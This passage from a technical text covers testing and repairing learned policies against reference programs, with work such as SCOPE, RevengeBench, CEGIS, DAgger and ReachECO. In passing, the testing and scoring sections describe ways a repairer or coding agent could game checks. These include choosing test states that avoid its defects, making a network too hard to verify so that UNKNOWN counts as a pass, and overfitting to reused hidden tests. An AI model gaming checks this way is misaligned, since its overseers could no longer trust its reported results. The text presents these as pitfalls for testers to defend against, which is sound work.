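The random check had a 97 per cent chance of missing the final round. That chance would have been almost zero with T = 4 and about 61 per cent with T = 6. The reference game was certain to reach the final round. It included two states from that round, one before each guess, and the model was wrong about both players' types in each, which accounts for the four mismatches.

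The tree search also reached the final round, 16 moves deep, without a planner to guide it. It expanded 17 states and checked both players' beliefs in each. The search was quick because every unsafe move ends the game, which leaves only one branch to follow, while most games have many more.

### Why the copy must not choose the test states

In all three checks, the faulty model did not affect which states the test visited. A planner that used a faulty model to choose its moves might avoid the positions where the model was wrong. For example, if a model of Beacon wrongly treated some safe moves as unsafe, its planner might end games before the final round, and the test would then miss a second error in that round.

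This problem affects two deterministic policies less when they run from the same fixed starting states, because they visit the same states until they first disagree. But the problem returns if the copy, or the coding agent that wrote it, chooses the starting states and leaves out those that lead to a defect.

Timing matters too. If the tester draws N random games after the model is final and finds no mismatch, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of random games that reach an error is at most ln(1/δ)/N. This is the 3/n rule from the previous section, and for 2,000 games it gives 0.15 per cent. If the developer used the same games to build the model, Aguilar Martín's bound becomes

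((ℓ + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/N,

where ℓ is the maximum length of the program in bits. For a program of 10,000 bits and 2,000 games, the bound is about 3.5. A share can't exceed 1, so the result guarantees nothing.

Even the first bound covers only random games. Beacon's faulty model satisfies it because only 1 random game in 65,536 reaches the error, although every game between competent players does. To cover competent play, the tester has to include it in the sample. If each game has a probability λ of being a reference game, the bound on errors in reference play is ln(1/δ)/(λN). With 2,000 games and λ = ½, that is 0.3 per cent. With only one reference game in 2,000, the bound is about 3, which again guarantees nothing. One game was still enough in Beacon because every reference game reaches the faulty states. In the braking example, only 3 per cent of starts lead to the defect, so one reference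 run would probably miss it.

The guarantee also applies only to the reference planner that played the games. A different skilled player might reach other positions. The tree search doesn't depend on a particular player, but finding no disagreement proves agreement only if the search has covered every reachable state.

### SCOPE: searching for gaps between a program and a written policy

Sometimes the reference is a text instead of a program, such as a company's rules on when a support conversation should go to a human. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, turn such rules into a program that puts narrow questions to a small language model and combines the answers in Python code. They then use two adversaries, both language models, to look for inputs on which the program and the text might differ:

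- The *systemic* adversary reads the whole program and looks for a missing clause, a forgotten exception or a wrong combination of clauses.
- The *local* adversary takes one question at a time, looks at the inputs that question has received, and writes new ones where its wording may not match the clause it stands for.

Each adversary also predicts the label that the policy requires. A third model, the teacher, applies the full policy without seeing that label, and the sample enters the training set only if the two labels match. This filters out some mistakes, but the adversary and the teacher could misinterpret a clause in the same way because Claude Opus 4.8 filled all of these roles. The filter may also remove cases where the policy is ambiguous, which the policy's owners might want to know about.

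Mazza and Levi tested SCOPE on four tasks, with three different models answering the questions. It had the best or joint best accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations. To see whether the adversaries helped, they ran the method with and without them, five times each, using the weakest of the three models. Accuracy on human-labelled test cases was as follows, with a measure of overlap for the last task, which can have several correct labels:

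| Task | Without adversaries | With adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a critic of fitness-coaching messages | 0.783 | 0.839 |
| Deciding whether an agent escalated a support conversation correctly | 0.816 | 0.815 |
| Checking an agent's research plan | 0.813 | 0.865 |
| Identifying the dashboard tiles a user means | 0.744 | 0.782 |

The gains on three tasks were statistically significant, though two only narrowly, with p-values of 0.033 and 0.045. The adversaries made no difference on the escalation task. These results support using such a search to improve a program, but a program isn't necessarily faithful to its policy when the adversaries find nothing, since a language model may fail to think of the right case.

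### RevengeBench: experiments on a policy that nobody can inspect

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs from their behaviour. The tester can neither read the reference policy nor place it in a chosen state. The programs have up to 443 lines of code and come from five games, including poker and a simulated tank battle.

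Over five rounds, each model observed the hidden policy's play and revised its own version of the policy. It could also design up to five experiments per round by writing opponents, or *probes*, that might push the hidden policy into situations that revealed more about its behavior. In one snake game experiment, GPT-5 wrote a probe that avoided walls and other obstacles so that games would last longer and show more varied states.

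Rahmani and colleagues scored the reconstructions in lockstep, on states from new games played by the hidden policy. The score is the average distance between the two policies' actions, from 0 for identical actions to 1, so a poker bet of 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a smaller error than folding. They measured how much of the starting program's distance each model had removed at its best round. The 12 models ranged from 34 per cent for GPT-oss-120b to 72 per cent for GPT-5. No model removed at least 99 per cent of the distance for more than 7 of the 75 targets.

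The reconstructions were still useful. In a separate tournament, programs written by models that had the reconstructed code beat the hidden policy more often than programs written by models without it, but less often than programs written by models that had the true code.

Rahmani and colleagues tested whether experiments help by comparing four models with and without probes. Probes improved the result in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, but most gains were small. The average distance fell by 0.052 for DeepSeek v4 Pro and by 0.013 for GPT-5, and hardly changed for the other two. GPT-5.4-mini often wrote probes that stood still or did nothing, which were unlikely to draw new behavior from the hidden policy. Repeated runs with one model also varied widely in three of the five games, so small differences in those games are weak evidence.

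If a reconstruction matches the hidden policy in every game observed, the two may be equivalent, or they may differ only in situations that no opponent has yet provoked.

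## Feeding counterexamples back into repair

A counterexample gives the developer one state where the policy is wrong, and the action the reference program takes there. It doesn't show which other states the repair should change. Suppose a search on the braking controller returns (39, 8, 1). The developer sees that at speed 8 the policy brakes only at gaps up to 38, while the reference program brakes up to 42, and raises the policy's threshold to 42.

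That fixes the counterexample. But the reference program uses the threshold of 42 only when b = 1. When b = 0 its threshold is 38, and the developer has changed the policy for both values of the flag. The table compares this repair with one limited to b = 1:

| Policy | Differing states | Reachable differing states | Starts that lead to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 8 | 1 | 30 of 1,000 |
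| Threshold of 42 at speed 8 for both flags | 8 | 4 | 36 of 1,000 |
| Threshold of 42 at speed 8 for b = 1 only | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first repair removes four disagreements in states where b = 1 and creates four in states where b = 0. Every state with b = 0 is a permitted start, so all four new disagreements are reachable. The share of matching states is 99.6 per cent before and after the repair, so it does not show this change. The repaired policy is a worse copy of the reference program, but it would do better on a collision test because it collides from 48 fewer starts, including 18 from which the reference program collides.

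### Counterexample-guided synthesis

In *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS, a program searches a fixed class of candidates with the help of a checker. For an equivalence check, the loop has four steps:

1. Start with an empty list of examples.
2. Pick a candidate that takes the listed action in every listed state. If there is none, stop, because no candidate in the class is correct.
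3. Compare the candidate with the reference program. If the checker proves that they agree, stop with that candidate.
4. Otherwise, add the counterexample and the reference program's action to the list, and go back to step 2.

If the class is finite and the checker is complete, meaning that it always finishes and finds a counterexample whenever one exists, the loop must end. Each failed candidate contradicts the example just added to the list, so the loop never picks it again, and a class of N candidates needs at most N checks. A correct candidate agrees with every example, so the loop never discards it. The loop therefore ends with either a correct candidate or a proof that the class contains none.

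The number of states also limits the number of checks. Each candidate matches all earlier examples, so each counterexample must be a new state. With 2,000 states, the loop needs at most 2,001 checks, including a final one that finds no counterexample, even though there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible braking policies.

A narrower class can reduce this further. Suppose every candidate has one braking threshold for each of the 20 combinations of speed and flag. Each threshold has 101 options, from never braking to braking at every gap up to 99. If the search always proposes the middle of the remaining options, each counterexample eliminates at least half of them for one combination. Six counterexamples are enough to determine a threshold, so the whole controller takes at most 120 counterexamples and a final check. One counterexample can correct many states because every candidate switches between braking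 and not braking at most once as the gap grows.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measured how much counterexamples help repair small Boolean programs, which combine true-or-false inputs with AND, OR and XOR (true if exactly one of two inputs is true). One search tried candidates in a fixed order. The other used the same order but skipped any candidate that contradicted an earlier counterexample. With eight inputs and 2,187 candidates, the first search made 1,094 calls to the checker on average, and the second made 10.42. Lu also proves that both searches return the same program. The second search saves only checker calls, because it still has to test each skipped candidate against the earlier counterexamples.

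The loop can run forever if the class is infinite. Suppose the gap can be any real number, the correct threshold is 42 and the first candidate's is 38. The checker returns the gap halfway between the candidate's threshold and 42, and the developer raises the threshold to that gap. The thresholds are 40, 41, 41.5 and so on. After n rounds the threshold is 42 − 4/2ⁿ, which never reaches 42, even though every counterexample is valid and the developer keeps them all.

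With an incomplete checker, the loop may instead stop with a wrong candidate. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) distinguishes verifiers, which find a counterexample for every unsafe policy, from falsifiers, which return only real counterexamples but may miss some. A repair loop with a verifier produces a safe policy if it ends, but it is not guaranteed to end.

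Repair can cycle even with a finite class and a complete checker if the developer doesn't keep old counterexamples. After the first repair above, the checker may return (39, 8, 0), where the policy should not brake. A developer who considers only that state might lower the threshold back to 38, which restores the original policy and its error. Boetius and Leue warn that their own method could similarly return a network to its initial weights, and they propose keeping earlier failures to prevent this.

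### When the permitted edits exclude every correct program

If the developer keeps both (39, 8, 1) and (39, 8, 0), no single threshold at speed 8 can be right, because the policy must brake at a gap of 39 in the first state but not in the second. A developer who can change the thresholds but can't make them depend on the flag therefore can't repair the policy, even with further rounds.

The same argument applies to layers of a network. If two states produce the same values in every unit of a hidden layer, and the later layers receive nothing else, no edit to the later layers can make the network produce different outputs for the two states. If the reference program produces different outputs for them, the repair has to change an earlier layer.

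Lu proves a result of this kind for a whole family of Boolean programs. Each program is a tree with d inputs at the bottom, where d is a power of two and at least 4. Every node above the inputs combines the two values below it. All nodes start as AND, and a repair may change a permitted node to OR or XOR. The target is

(all inputs in the left half are true) OR (all inputs in the right half are true).

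Suppose the repair may change any node except the one at the top. When every input in the left half of the tree is 1 and every input in the right half is 0, the target gives 1. The right half gives 0 whichever operations the repair chooses, because AND, OR and XOR all turn two zeros into zero. The top node is still AND, so the whole program gives 0. No permitted program matches the target, so better search or feedback can't help. If the repair may also change the top node, replacing its AND with OR is enough.

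The proof depends on which edits are permitted. If a repair could insert a NOT, for instance, the right half could turn its zeros into a one, and the proof would no longer work.

Without such a proof, a language model doing the repair may not notice that the task is impossible. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave models a mix of difficult edits and edits the researchers considered infeasible because the network had never learned the necessary knowledge. The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every such task, about the same as guessing, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.260.

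### DAgger: examples from the learner's own runs

A copy trained only on the reference program's runs may never have seen the states that follow its own mistakes. DAgger, short for *dataset aggregation*, is the training method that Ross and colleagues proposed to address this:

1. Run the reference program and record its action in each state.
2. Train the learner on all the records.
3. Run the learner and let it choose the actions.
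4. Ask the reference program for its action in every state the learner visited, add these to the records and go back to step 2.

The original method can also let the reference program choose some of the actions in step 3. After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the version that performs best on separate validation data.

In the braking example, the learned policy makes seven decisions from (47, 9, 0) before it collides. The reference program would brake in all seven states, and the learned policy differs only at (39, 8, 1). The next five states, from (30, 9, 0) to (4, 5, 1), don't occur in the reference program's run from the same start. DAgger still adds them to the training data, so the next version also learns what to do after the mistake. Here the harness must set b from the learned policy's actions, whereas in a lockstep comparison it sets b from the reference program's.

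DAgger can usually use a program as its reference, but not a set of recorded runs, because it needs the reference's action in any state the learner reaches. Its guarantee is also weaker than that of CEGIS. Training reduces the average error over all the records but may leave some of them wrong, and the learner's runs may not visit every state where the policies differ.

Lehmann used DAgger to train networks for grid games, with an exact planner as the teacher. These networks, and others that Lehmann trained on the same levels, solved at most 11 per cent of episodes on new levels, while networks whose weights a language model had written solved up to 56 per cent. The same kind of network could learn the new levels when Lehmann included them in training, so the architecture was not the limit. The language models had more information than the trained networks because they had read the games'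 source code. Labels from the learner's own runs correct it in the situations it visits, which here did not include the new levels.

### How far a repair spreads

Retraining can change a policy's action in any state, because each training step adjusts most of the weights and each weight usually affects many states. In Lehmann's study, further training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, ruined the networks whose weights were written by language models. The first update alone removed most of their success. A random change of the same size also removed most of it, which suggests that the networks could not tolerate changes of that size in any direction. Two of three language models could write weights that withstood about 10,000 times more noise, but PPO's first update to those networks was 10 to 100 times larger and still removed most of their success.

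A direct edit changes only selected weights. If a developer changes only the weights leading out of one hidden ReLU unit, the output can change only in states where that unit is above 0, which limits the damage if few states activate it. In the clinical networks described earlier, fine-tuning changed nearly all 433 parameters, while a language model's successful edits changed a median of three and usually caused no new errors.

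Larger networks are harder to edit. Marasini and colleagues multiply a repair's score by e^(−2.23D), where D is the drop in performance on other tasks, so a drop of 0.1 reduces the score by 20 per cent. On 13 repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.404 out of 1, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.571 on the nine it attempted. When repairing a language model, none of the models did nearly as well as a fix found by gradient descent. The true scores may be higher, because runs that an automatic audit flagged counted as zero until someone reviewed them.

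A local patch leaves the original policy in place and adds a correction that applies only in chosen states. For the braking controller, it could make the policy brake whenever v = 8, b = 1 and g is between 39 and 42. That would remove the four disagreements at speed 8 and change no other decision.

Changing a policy's actions in a few states can change which states its runs reach later. A run that reached (30, 9, 0) before the patch now reaches (32, 7, 1), where the policy might have another error. A tester therefore has to repeat the closed-loop check after even the smallest patch.

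### Local patches that account for later steps

ReachECO, a repair method that Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, uses local patches to make a controller meet a safety requirement. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one action in each. The controllers in their tests are circuits of lookup tables, which developers can train by gradient descent. The method works as follows:

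1. Starting from the permitted starts, compute boxes that contain every state the system could reach at the next step.
2. If the controller's action in a box could lead to an unsafe state, look for a different action there.
3. If no action in that box is safe, go back one step and look for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer. Repeat this as far back as necessary.
4. When every failure has a safe alternative, use a constraint solver to choose one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements, while staying close to the original controller.
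5. Resume the check from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

The braking example shows why step 3 is necessary. A collision is already certain at (30, 9, 0), so the repair has to change the policy at the earlier state (39, 8, 1).

If π₀ is the original controller, the patched one is

π′(x) = π₀(x) + the sum of g_q(x)Δ_q over all repaired cells q.

Here g_q(x) is 1 if x lies in cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction for that cell. The correction is exactly zero outside the repaired cells. The method always ends if the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite, though it may return UNKNOWN instead of a repair. Kresse and colleagues also prove that an exhaustive version finds a repair if there is one that the method's approximate calculations can confirm as safe.

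In their main test, a car had to avoid hitting a slower vehicle ahead. Some methods received the *losing set*, the states from which a collision is unavoidable, while others had to work from the definition of a collision alone. The results below are averages over five controllers, except for REASSURE, an existing patching method, which they report for only one network:

| Repair | Original controller | Information | Proved safe | States with a changed action |
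|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO patches | Lookup-table circuit | Losing set | Yes | 8.2 per cent |
| Fine-tuning on failures | Lookup-table circuit | Losing set | Yes | 96.9 per cent |
| Fine-tuning on failures | ReLU network | Losing set | Yes | 47.8 per cent |
| REASSURE patches | ReLU network | Losing set | Verifier could not process it | 1.2 per cent |
| ReachECO patches | Lookup-table circuit | Collisions only | Yes | 12.6 per cent |
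| Further training in simulation | ReLU network | Collisions only | No | 41.4 per cent |

The two rows for lookup-table circuits with the losing set give the fairest comparison. Fine-tuning changed almost every action, even though its training data included safe actions from the original controller to discourage unnecessary changes. REASSURE made the smallest change, partly because it started with a safer network.

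After the repairs, the average reward of the five controllers in this task rose from 2,434 to 3,861. In a second task, docking a spacecraft, ReachECO repaired the controller with the most unsafe behaviour by changing 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total. In a third, a car controller had shown no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier could not prove it safe. Changing 39 cells was enough to obtain a proof. Simulated runs rarely visited some of these cells, so the original controller may have had a rare fault, or the verifier's approximate boxes may have included states that the car could not reach.

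ReachECO enforces a safety requirement, so its patches could make a copy disagree with an unsafe reference program. In an equivalence loop, each correction Δ_q would have to come from the reference program's action instead. This is straightforward if the reference program also takes a single action throughout the cell; otherwise, the patch needs smaller cells.

A developer can also leave the network as it is and override its unsafe actions at run time. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) uses a counterexample-guided (CEGIS) loop to build a simple program that approximates a network and is provably safe. The program runs beside the network and takes over whenever the network's next action would leave a region known to be safe. Enforcing agreement with a reference program this way would require running the reference program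 at every step, which would make the learned copy unnecessary.

### A model checker as the judge

Gross's pipeline gives a language model several kinds of feedback on the policy networks it writes. The model receives the environment's source code, the requirement and the shape of the network. It returns the weights, along with 5 to 20 states and the action the network should take in each. The pipeline runs the network in those states and reports any action that differs from the expected one, which catches errors in turning the intended behavior into weights.

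The repair step based on a dataset of optimal actions shows the model up to 200 states where the network is wrong. The model-checking step shows it the probability of meeting the requirement, up to 200 reachable states with the network's actions, and one simulated run, but not which actions caused the failure. Each step takes up to five rounds, and the pipeline returns the best network that the model checker, Storm, has checked.

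Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, three times each in three small environments: Frozen Lake, a taxi that must complete two jobs without running out of fuel, and a simplified stock market. All 18 networks the models wrote reached the best possible probability of success (0.822 on Frozen Lake and 1 in the others) in their first version, before any dataset or model-checking feedback. These runs therefore show that the models could write good policies, but they don't test the repair loop.

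The runs also show that the share of correct actions can be a poor measure of whether a policy completes its task. Two of DeepSeek's taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39 per cent of states but completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result.

Another six runs added the safety requirement that, until both jobs are complete, the taxi must never have less than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. All six ended with a network that met the requirement with probability 1. One was the run described earlier, in which dataset repair broke the requirement and feedback from the model checker restored it. The network as first written met the requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of states. After the dataset repair, it chose an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of states but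 met the requirement with probability 0. The remaining 1.6 per cent was at most about 110 states, but the taxi's route must have included at least one where a suboptimal action led it to break the requirement.

This was the only run of the 24 in which model-checking feedback repaired a network. The study therefore gives good reason to check the final policy, but it is weak evidence that language models can reliably use the checker's results to repair one.

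A passed check also applies only to the task in the requirement. Gross took the six networks written for two taxi jobs and tested them on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. Those two failed after the second job, in states the original requirement did not cover.

Many errors were much simpler. Of the 95 answers from the language models across all runs, 40 had the wrong network shape, usually a matrix with one or two rows too many or too few. The pipeline caught these before running the model checker.

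### Old evidence and unnecessary revisions

Repair loops can also lose a correct program after finding it. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, had a language model with 7 billion parameters revise 30 faulty Python functions. It had to make three revisions, even if the code was already correct. With an up-to-date test report before each revision, the results were:

| Revision | Correct now | Correct at this or an earlier revision |
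|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0 per cent | 82.0 per cent |
| 2 | 67.3 per cent | 84.7 per cent |
| 3 | 69.3 per cent | 85.3 per cent |

By the end, 16 per cent of runs had produced a correct version and then replaced it with an incorrect one. Counting a run as successful if any of its versions was correct would have shown steady improvement.

Gao and colleagues describe the trade-off with two rates. Let q be the share of programs that are correct, α the probability that a revision repairs a wrong program, and β the probability that it breaks a correct one. One more revision changes the share by

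(1 − q)α − qβ.

Another round of revision lowers the proportion of correct programs, q, when q is above α/(α + β), where α is the proportion of wrong programs that a revision repairs and β is the proportion of correct programs that it breaks. If a revision repairs 30 per cent of wrong programs and breaks 10 per cent of correct ones, another round does harm once more than 75 per cent are correct.

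A second experiment tested whether outdated evidence makes this worse. The researchers gave the language model correct programs with either a current test report or a stale one from an earlier, faulty version. A 14-billion-parameter model broke 34 of 135 programs after a stale report and 4 of 135 after a current one, a statistically significant difference. It broke 17 after neutral text of the same length, so part of the effect may come from a long prompt encouraging edits. The 7-billion-parameter model broke 12 after stale reports and 5 after current ones, a difference that was not significant.

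In one task, the correct program shifted each letter by 4 places, while an earlier version had shifted it by 12. When given the old report, the smaller model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five attempts. The report's inputs and expected outputs were correct, but the failures it described came from code that had since been replaced.

The tester can still keep old counterexamples when the copy changes. The state (39, 8, 1) and the reference program's decision to brake there remain valid as long as the reference stays the same. Only the record of the copy's action goes out of date. The tester should therefore run the current copy on each stored state and report a failure only if the copy still gets it wrong. Storing a hash of the copy (a short code computed from its contents) with each result makes outdated results easy to detect.

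Gao and colleagues then tested a guard that accepted only evidence about the current code, adopted a revision only if it passed extra tests, and otherwise kept the last version that had passed. The smaller model broke 13 of 135 correct programs without the guard and none with it. But repairs of wrong programs fell from 100 to 93 of 135, and the guard failed the study's preset test for keeping enough successful repairs. The guard's benefit is also uncertain because the 13 broken programs came from only three tasks. Larger models may behave differently, and tests on 24 real software bugs were inconclusive because they produced too few finished repairs.

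### What to test again after a repair

If the checker can cover every state, it should check them all after each repair. Otherwise the tester needs a *regression set*, a collection of states to run again after every change. Old counterexamples belong in it, but they aren't enough. The first braking repair passes on (39, 8, 1), but its new errors are all in states where the policy and the program agreed before.

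Random sampling is an inefficient way to find such errors. The repair introduced errors in 4 of the 1,992 states where the policy had agreed with the program, so a tester would need 1,491 random draws from those states for a 95 per cent chance of including one of the 4. Adding the neighbours of each counterexample to the regression set works better. These are the states reached by changing the gap or speed by 1 or flipping the flag. For (39, 8, 1) there are five, and one of them, (39, 8, 0), reveals the error. If a developer has edited a unit in a network, the regression set should also include states that activate that unit.

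The tester also needs fresh tests that the person or model doing the repair never sees, like the hidden worlds in Gallego's parity check. In a replay of the larger model's 69 broken programs, an extra set of tests caught 67, and only a further hidden set caught the other two.

Hiding a test isn't enough if the tester uses it repeatedly. Lu gives an example with N possible tasks and N candidate programs, each of which solves exactly one task. The tester secretly picks one task and uses it to test every candidate. The developer learns only whether each candidate passes, but by trying them all is certain to find one that does. With N = 100, that program solves only 1 per cent of tasks. If the tester instead picks a new task each time, the chance that at least one candidate passes in 100 attempts is

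1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

Fresh tests also have to become stricter over many rounds, as in Angluin's method. If a developer submits 20 braking policies that are each wrong in 3 per cent of runs, and the tester compares 99 random runs for each, the chance that at least one passes is about 63 per cent. Reducing each policy's chance of passing to 0.25 per cent keeps the chance that any of the 20 passes below 5 per cent, and requires 197 new runs per policy. If a run fails, the tester can give the counterexample to the developer and add it to the regression set.

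## When the check returns UNKNOWN

A repair loop needs a counterexample to continue or a proof to stop. UNKNOWN provides neither, and the right response depends on why the check ended without an answer.

### Why a check ends without an answer

The simplest cause is a limit on time or memory. Top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, so some pairs of networks may exceed any practical limit. The verdict then depends on the computer and the tool's settings as well as on the policies. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes how the organisers control for this by running every tool on standard hardware, with settings supplied by the tool's developers. A tester who reports UNKNOWN should likewise state the limit and the hardware.

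A check can also finish in time but return UNKNOWN because its bounds are too loose. Many verifiers compute a set that contains every output a network can produce, plus some that it can't. If an output in the set violates the claim, the check doesn't establish whether the network can produce that output.

ReLU units are one source of these extra outputs. The method that Teuber and colleagues build on treats a unit exactly if its input is always positive or always negative. If the input z can range from −2 to 2, the method replaces relu(z) with a band from z/2 to z/2 + 1. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the band allows anything up to 1. When two identical units are analysed separately, these bounds allow their outputs to differ by 1, although they never do. Such errors accumulate through the layers of both networks.

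A solver cannot answer some questions however long it runs. The braking threshold D(v) contains the product v(v + 1), and no algorithm can decide every formula that multiplies unbounded integer variables. Here v only runs from 0 to 9, so the tester can replace D(v) with a list of ten values. Other problems have no such workaround. Kresse and colleagues note that computing the exact reachable states is undecidable for general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

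The harness may fail too. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) studied archives of automatically generated patches for software bugs. Some programs had passed in one run and failed to compile in an identical one, and Nafis treats their correctness as unknown. A harness error is more harmful if the archive records it as a real failure. To measure how often this happens, Nafis looked for patches in which a language model had reproduced the developer's fix, which should always pass. One archive recorded 10.7 per cent of these copies as failing. On 51 bugs where both GPT-4 and a model called RepairLLaMA had reproduced the fix, the rate was 33.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 2.5 per cent for RepairLLaMA. Nafis reran 80 of the failures, and 68 of the 71 that gave a clear result passed. A tester can make the same check by running an exact copy of the reference program through the harness.

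Finally, the reference may not define the right behaviour. If the braking program reads past the end of its table at a speed of 10, more computing time won't show which action is correct. Nafis handled such cases by listing exclusions before testing, including the wording of error messages and the order of items in an unordered collection.

### UNKNOWN and "no counterexample found"

If a tester draws 748 braking states at random and the policies agree in all of them, the result is "no counterexample found". This completed test supports a bound on the disagreement rate, but it doesn't prove that the policies always agree. UNKNOWN means that a proof attempt was unfinished or inconclusive. It doesn't prove agreement either, and by itself it gives no bound, because the solver may have ruled out almost every possible disagreement or almost none.

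Si and Zhang (2026) show in *ScratchLens* that a tester can wrongly declare two programs equivalent if it takes a test that finds no difference as proof. ScratchLens compares programs in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners. It declares two programs equivalent only if it can prove they are, and different only if it finds a run or a structural fact that proves they differ. Otherwise it returns UNKNOWN. Si and Zhang also built a tester that ran each pair through five scenarios and declared the programs equivalent if it saw no difference. Of 158 pairs known to differ, this tester declared 28 equivalent, while ScratchLens declared none equivalent.

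### What 20 verdicts reveal about 2,000 states

Suppose a tester divides the 2,000 braking states into 20 slices of 100, one for each combination of speed and flag. A solver proves agreement in 17 slices, finds a counterexample in two (speeds 8 and 9 with b = 1), and returns UNKNOWN for one (speed 7 with b = 1).

Each refuted slice contains between 1 and 100 differing states, and the UNKNOWN slice contains between 0 and 100. The total is therefore between

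1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and 100 + 100 + 100 = 300,

so the policies agree in somewhere between 85 and 99.9 per cent of states. The true number of differing states is 8.

The tester can narrow the range with more information, such as knowing that each policy switches from braking to not braking at most once as the gap grows. Suppose the counterexamples are (39, 8, 1) and (48, 9, 1). At speed 8, the reference program brakes up to a gap of 42. The learned policy doesn't brake at 39, so it can't brake at 40, 41 or 42. That slice therefore has at least 4 differing states and at most 43, which is the count if the learned policy never brakes there. By the same argument, the slice at speed 9 has between 4 and 52 differing states.

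In the UNKNOWN slice, the reference program brakes at gaps up to 34. The learned policy might match it exactly, or it might brake at every gap and differ in 65 states. The total number of differing states is now between 8 and 160. Finding the learned policy's thresholds at speeds 8 and 9 by binary search would narrow the range to between 8 and 73, and all the remaining uncertainty would come from the UNKNOWN slice.

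### What each way of scoring rewards

Testers often report a single agreement rate, which means deciding how to count UNKNOWN. The table shows the share of slices that pass under three rules. In the second and third columns of results, someone has made more of the network too hard for the solver to analyse, without correcting any errors:

| How the tester counts UNKNOWN | 17 proved, 2 refuted, 1 UNKNOWN | 17 proved, 3 UNKNOWN | 1 proved, 19 UNKNOWN |
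|---|---|---|---|
| As a pass | 90 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| As a failure | 85 per cent | 85 per cent | 5 per cent |
| As missing data | 89.5 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

If UNKNOWN counts as a pass or as missing data, a person or model doing the repair can reach a perfect score by making the policy harder to analyse, for example by adding thousands of units whose effects cancel out. This can happen unintentionally, because a repair loop that keeps the best-scoring version will favour such policies.

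Counting UNKNOWN as a failure removes that advantage and rewards policies that are easy to verify. But an unproven slice then scores the same as a faulty one, so the repairer gains as much by making a correct slice easier to analyse as by fixing a real error.

The same rule can also favour a checker that guesses. Si and Zhang tested ScratchLens, the five-scenario tester and three language models on 444 pairs of programs:

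| Checker | Accuracy, with UNKNOWN as an error | Accuracy on decided pairs | Differing pairs declared equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScratchLens | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.7 per cent | 98.2 per cent | 8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 92.8 per cent | 96.9 per cent | 9 |
| Five scenarios | 89.9 per cent | 89.9 per cent | 28 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 84.9 per cent | 95.9 per cent | 15 |

If UNKNOWN counts as an error, the five-scenario tester ranks above Qwen3.6-plus because it always gives a verdict, even though it wrongly accepted almost twice as many differing pairs. Forcing a checker to return a verdict, as happened in some of the clinical network audits, creates a similar problem. It is safer to report the numbers proved, refuted and UNKNOWN separately, along with the range of results they allow.

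### Comparing repair methods while some results are undecided

A developer choosing between two repair methods may not need to resolve every UNKNOWN. Nafis calculates whether the unresolved cases could change which method is better. Suppose methods A and B each choose one patch for each of four bugs:

- For bug 1, A's patch is correct and B's is wrong.
- For bug 2, both choose the same patch.
- For bug 3, A's patch is unreviewed and B's is wrong.
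- For bug 4, A's patch is wrong and B's is unreviewed.

Let a and b be 1 if the unreviewed patches from A and B are correct, and 0 if they are wrong. The difference in success rates is

(1 + a − b)/4,

which lies between 0 and 0.5. Nafis calls a comparison *decided* if this range excludes zero and *open* otherwise. This one is open, because the methods could be tied. Setting both unknowns to 0, or both to 1, gives 0.25 and hides that possibility.

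Further tests might help, but they can only show that a patch is wrong. If a test refutes B's unreviewed patch, the range becomes 0.25 to 0.5 and A wins. If it refutes A's instead, the range becomes 0 to 0.25 and the comparison remains undecided. Without bug 1, the difference would be (a − b)/3, and tests could never decide the comparison because refuting both patches leaves a tie. In general, tests narrow the range towards the difference that would result if every unknown patch were wrong. If that difference is zero, only evidence that some patch is correct can decide the comparison.

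Nafis applied this to 55,466 patches for 488 Java bugs and compared one method of choosing patches with 16 alternatives. Only 3.9 per cent of the patches had no label, yet four of the 16 comparisons were open. Counting unlabelled patches as wrong would have given the method three wins, by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, and one tie. More evidence later decided all four in its favour, so the three wins were correct, but the original data did not support them. These four results are also more fragile than the others, since two to nine wrong labels would reopen each of them, compared with at least 29 for each of the other 12.

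The limit on testing also showed up in practice, when one comparison was still unresolved after 34.7 hours of test runs. Rerunning the supposed failures of patches equivalent to the developer's fix resolved it in 0.8 hours. An equivalence solver is less limited than a test because it can also prove that a copy is correct.

### Splitting, tighter bounds and longer runs

If the bounds are too loose, the usual remedy is to split the region. For example, in the UNKNOWN slice at speed 7 with b = 1, each policy might compute a score of 34 − g and brake if the score is at least 0. Over gaps from 0 to 99, both scores range from −65 to 34. A tool that tracks only these two ranges can't rule out that one policy brakes while the other doesn't.

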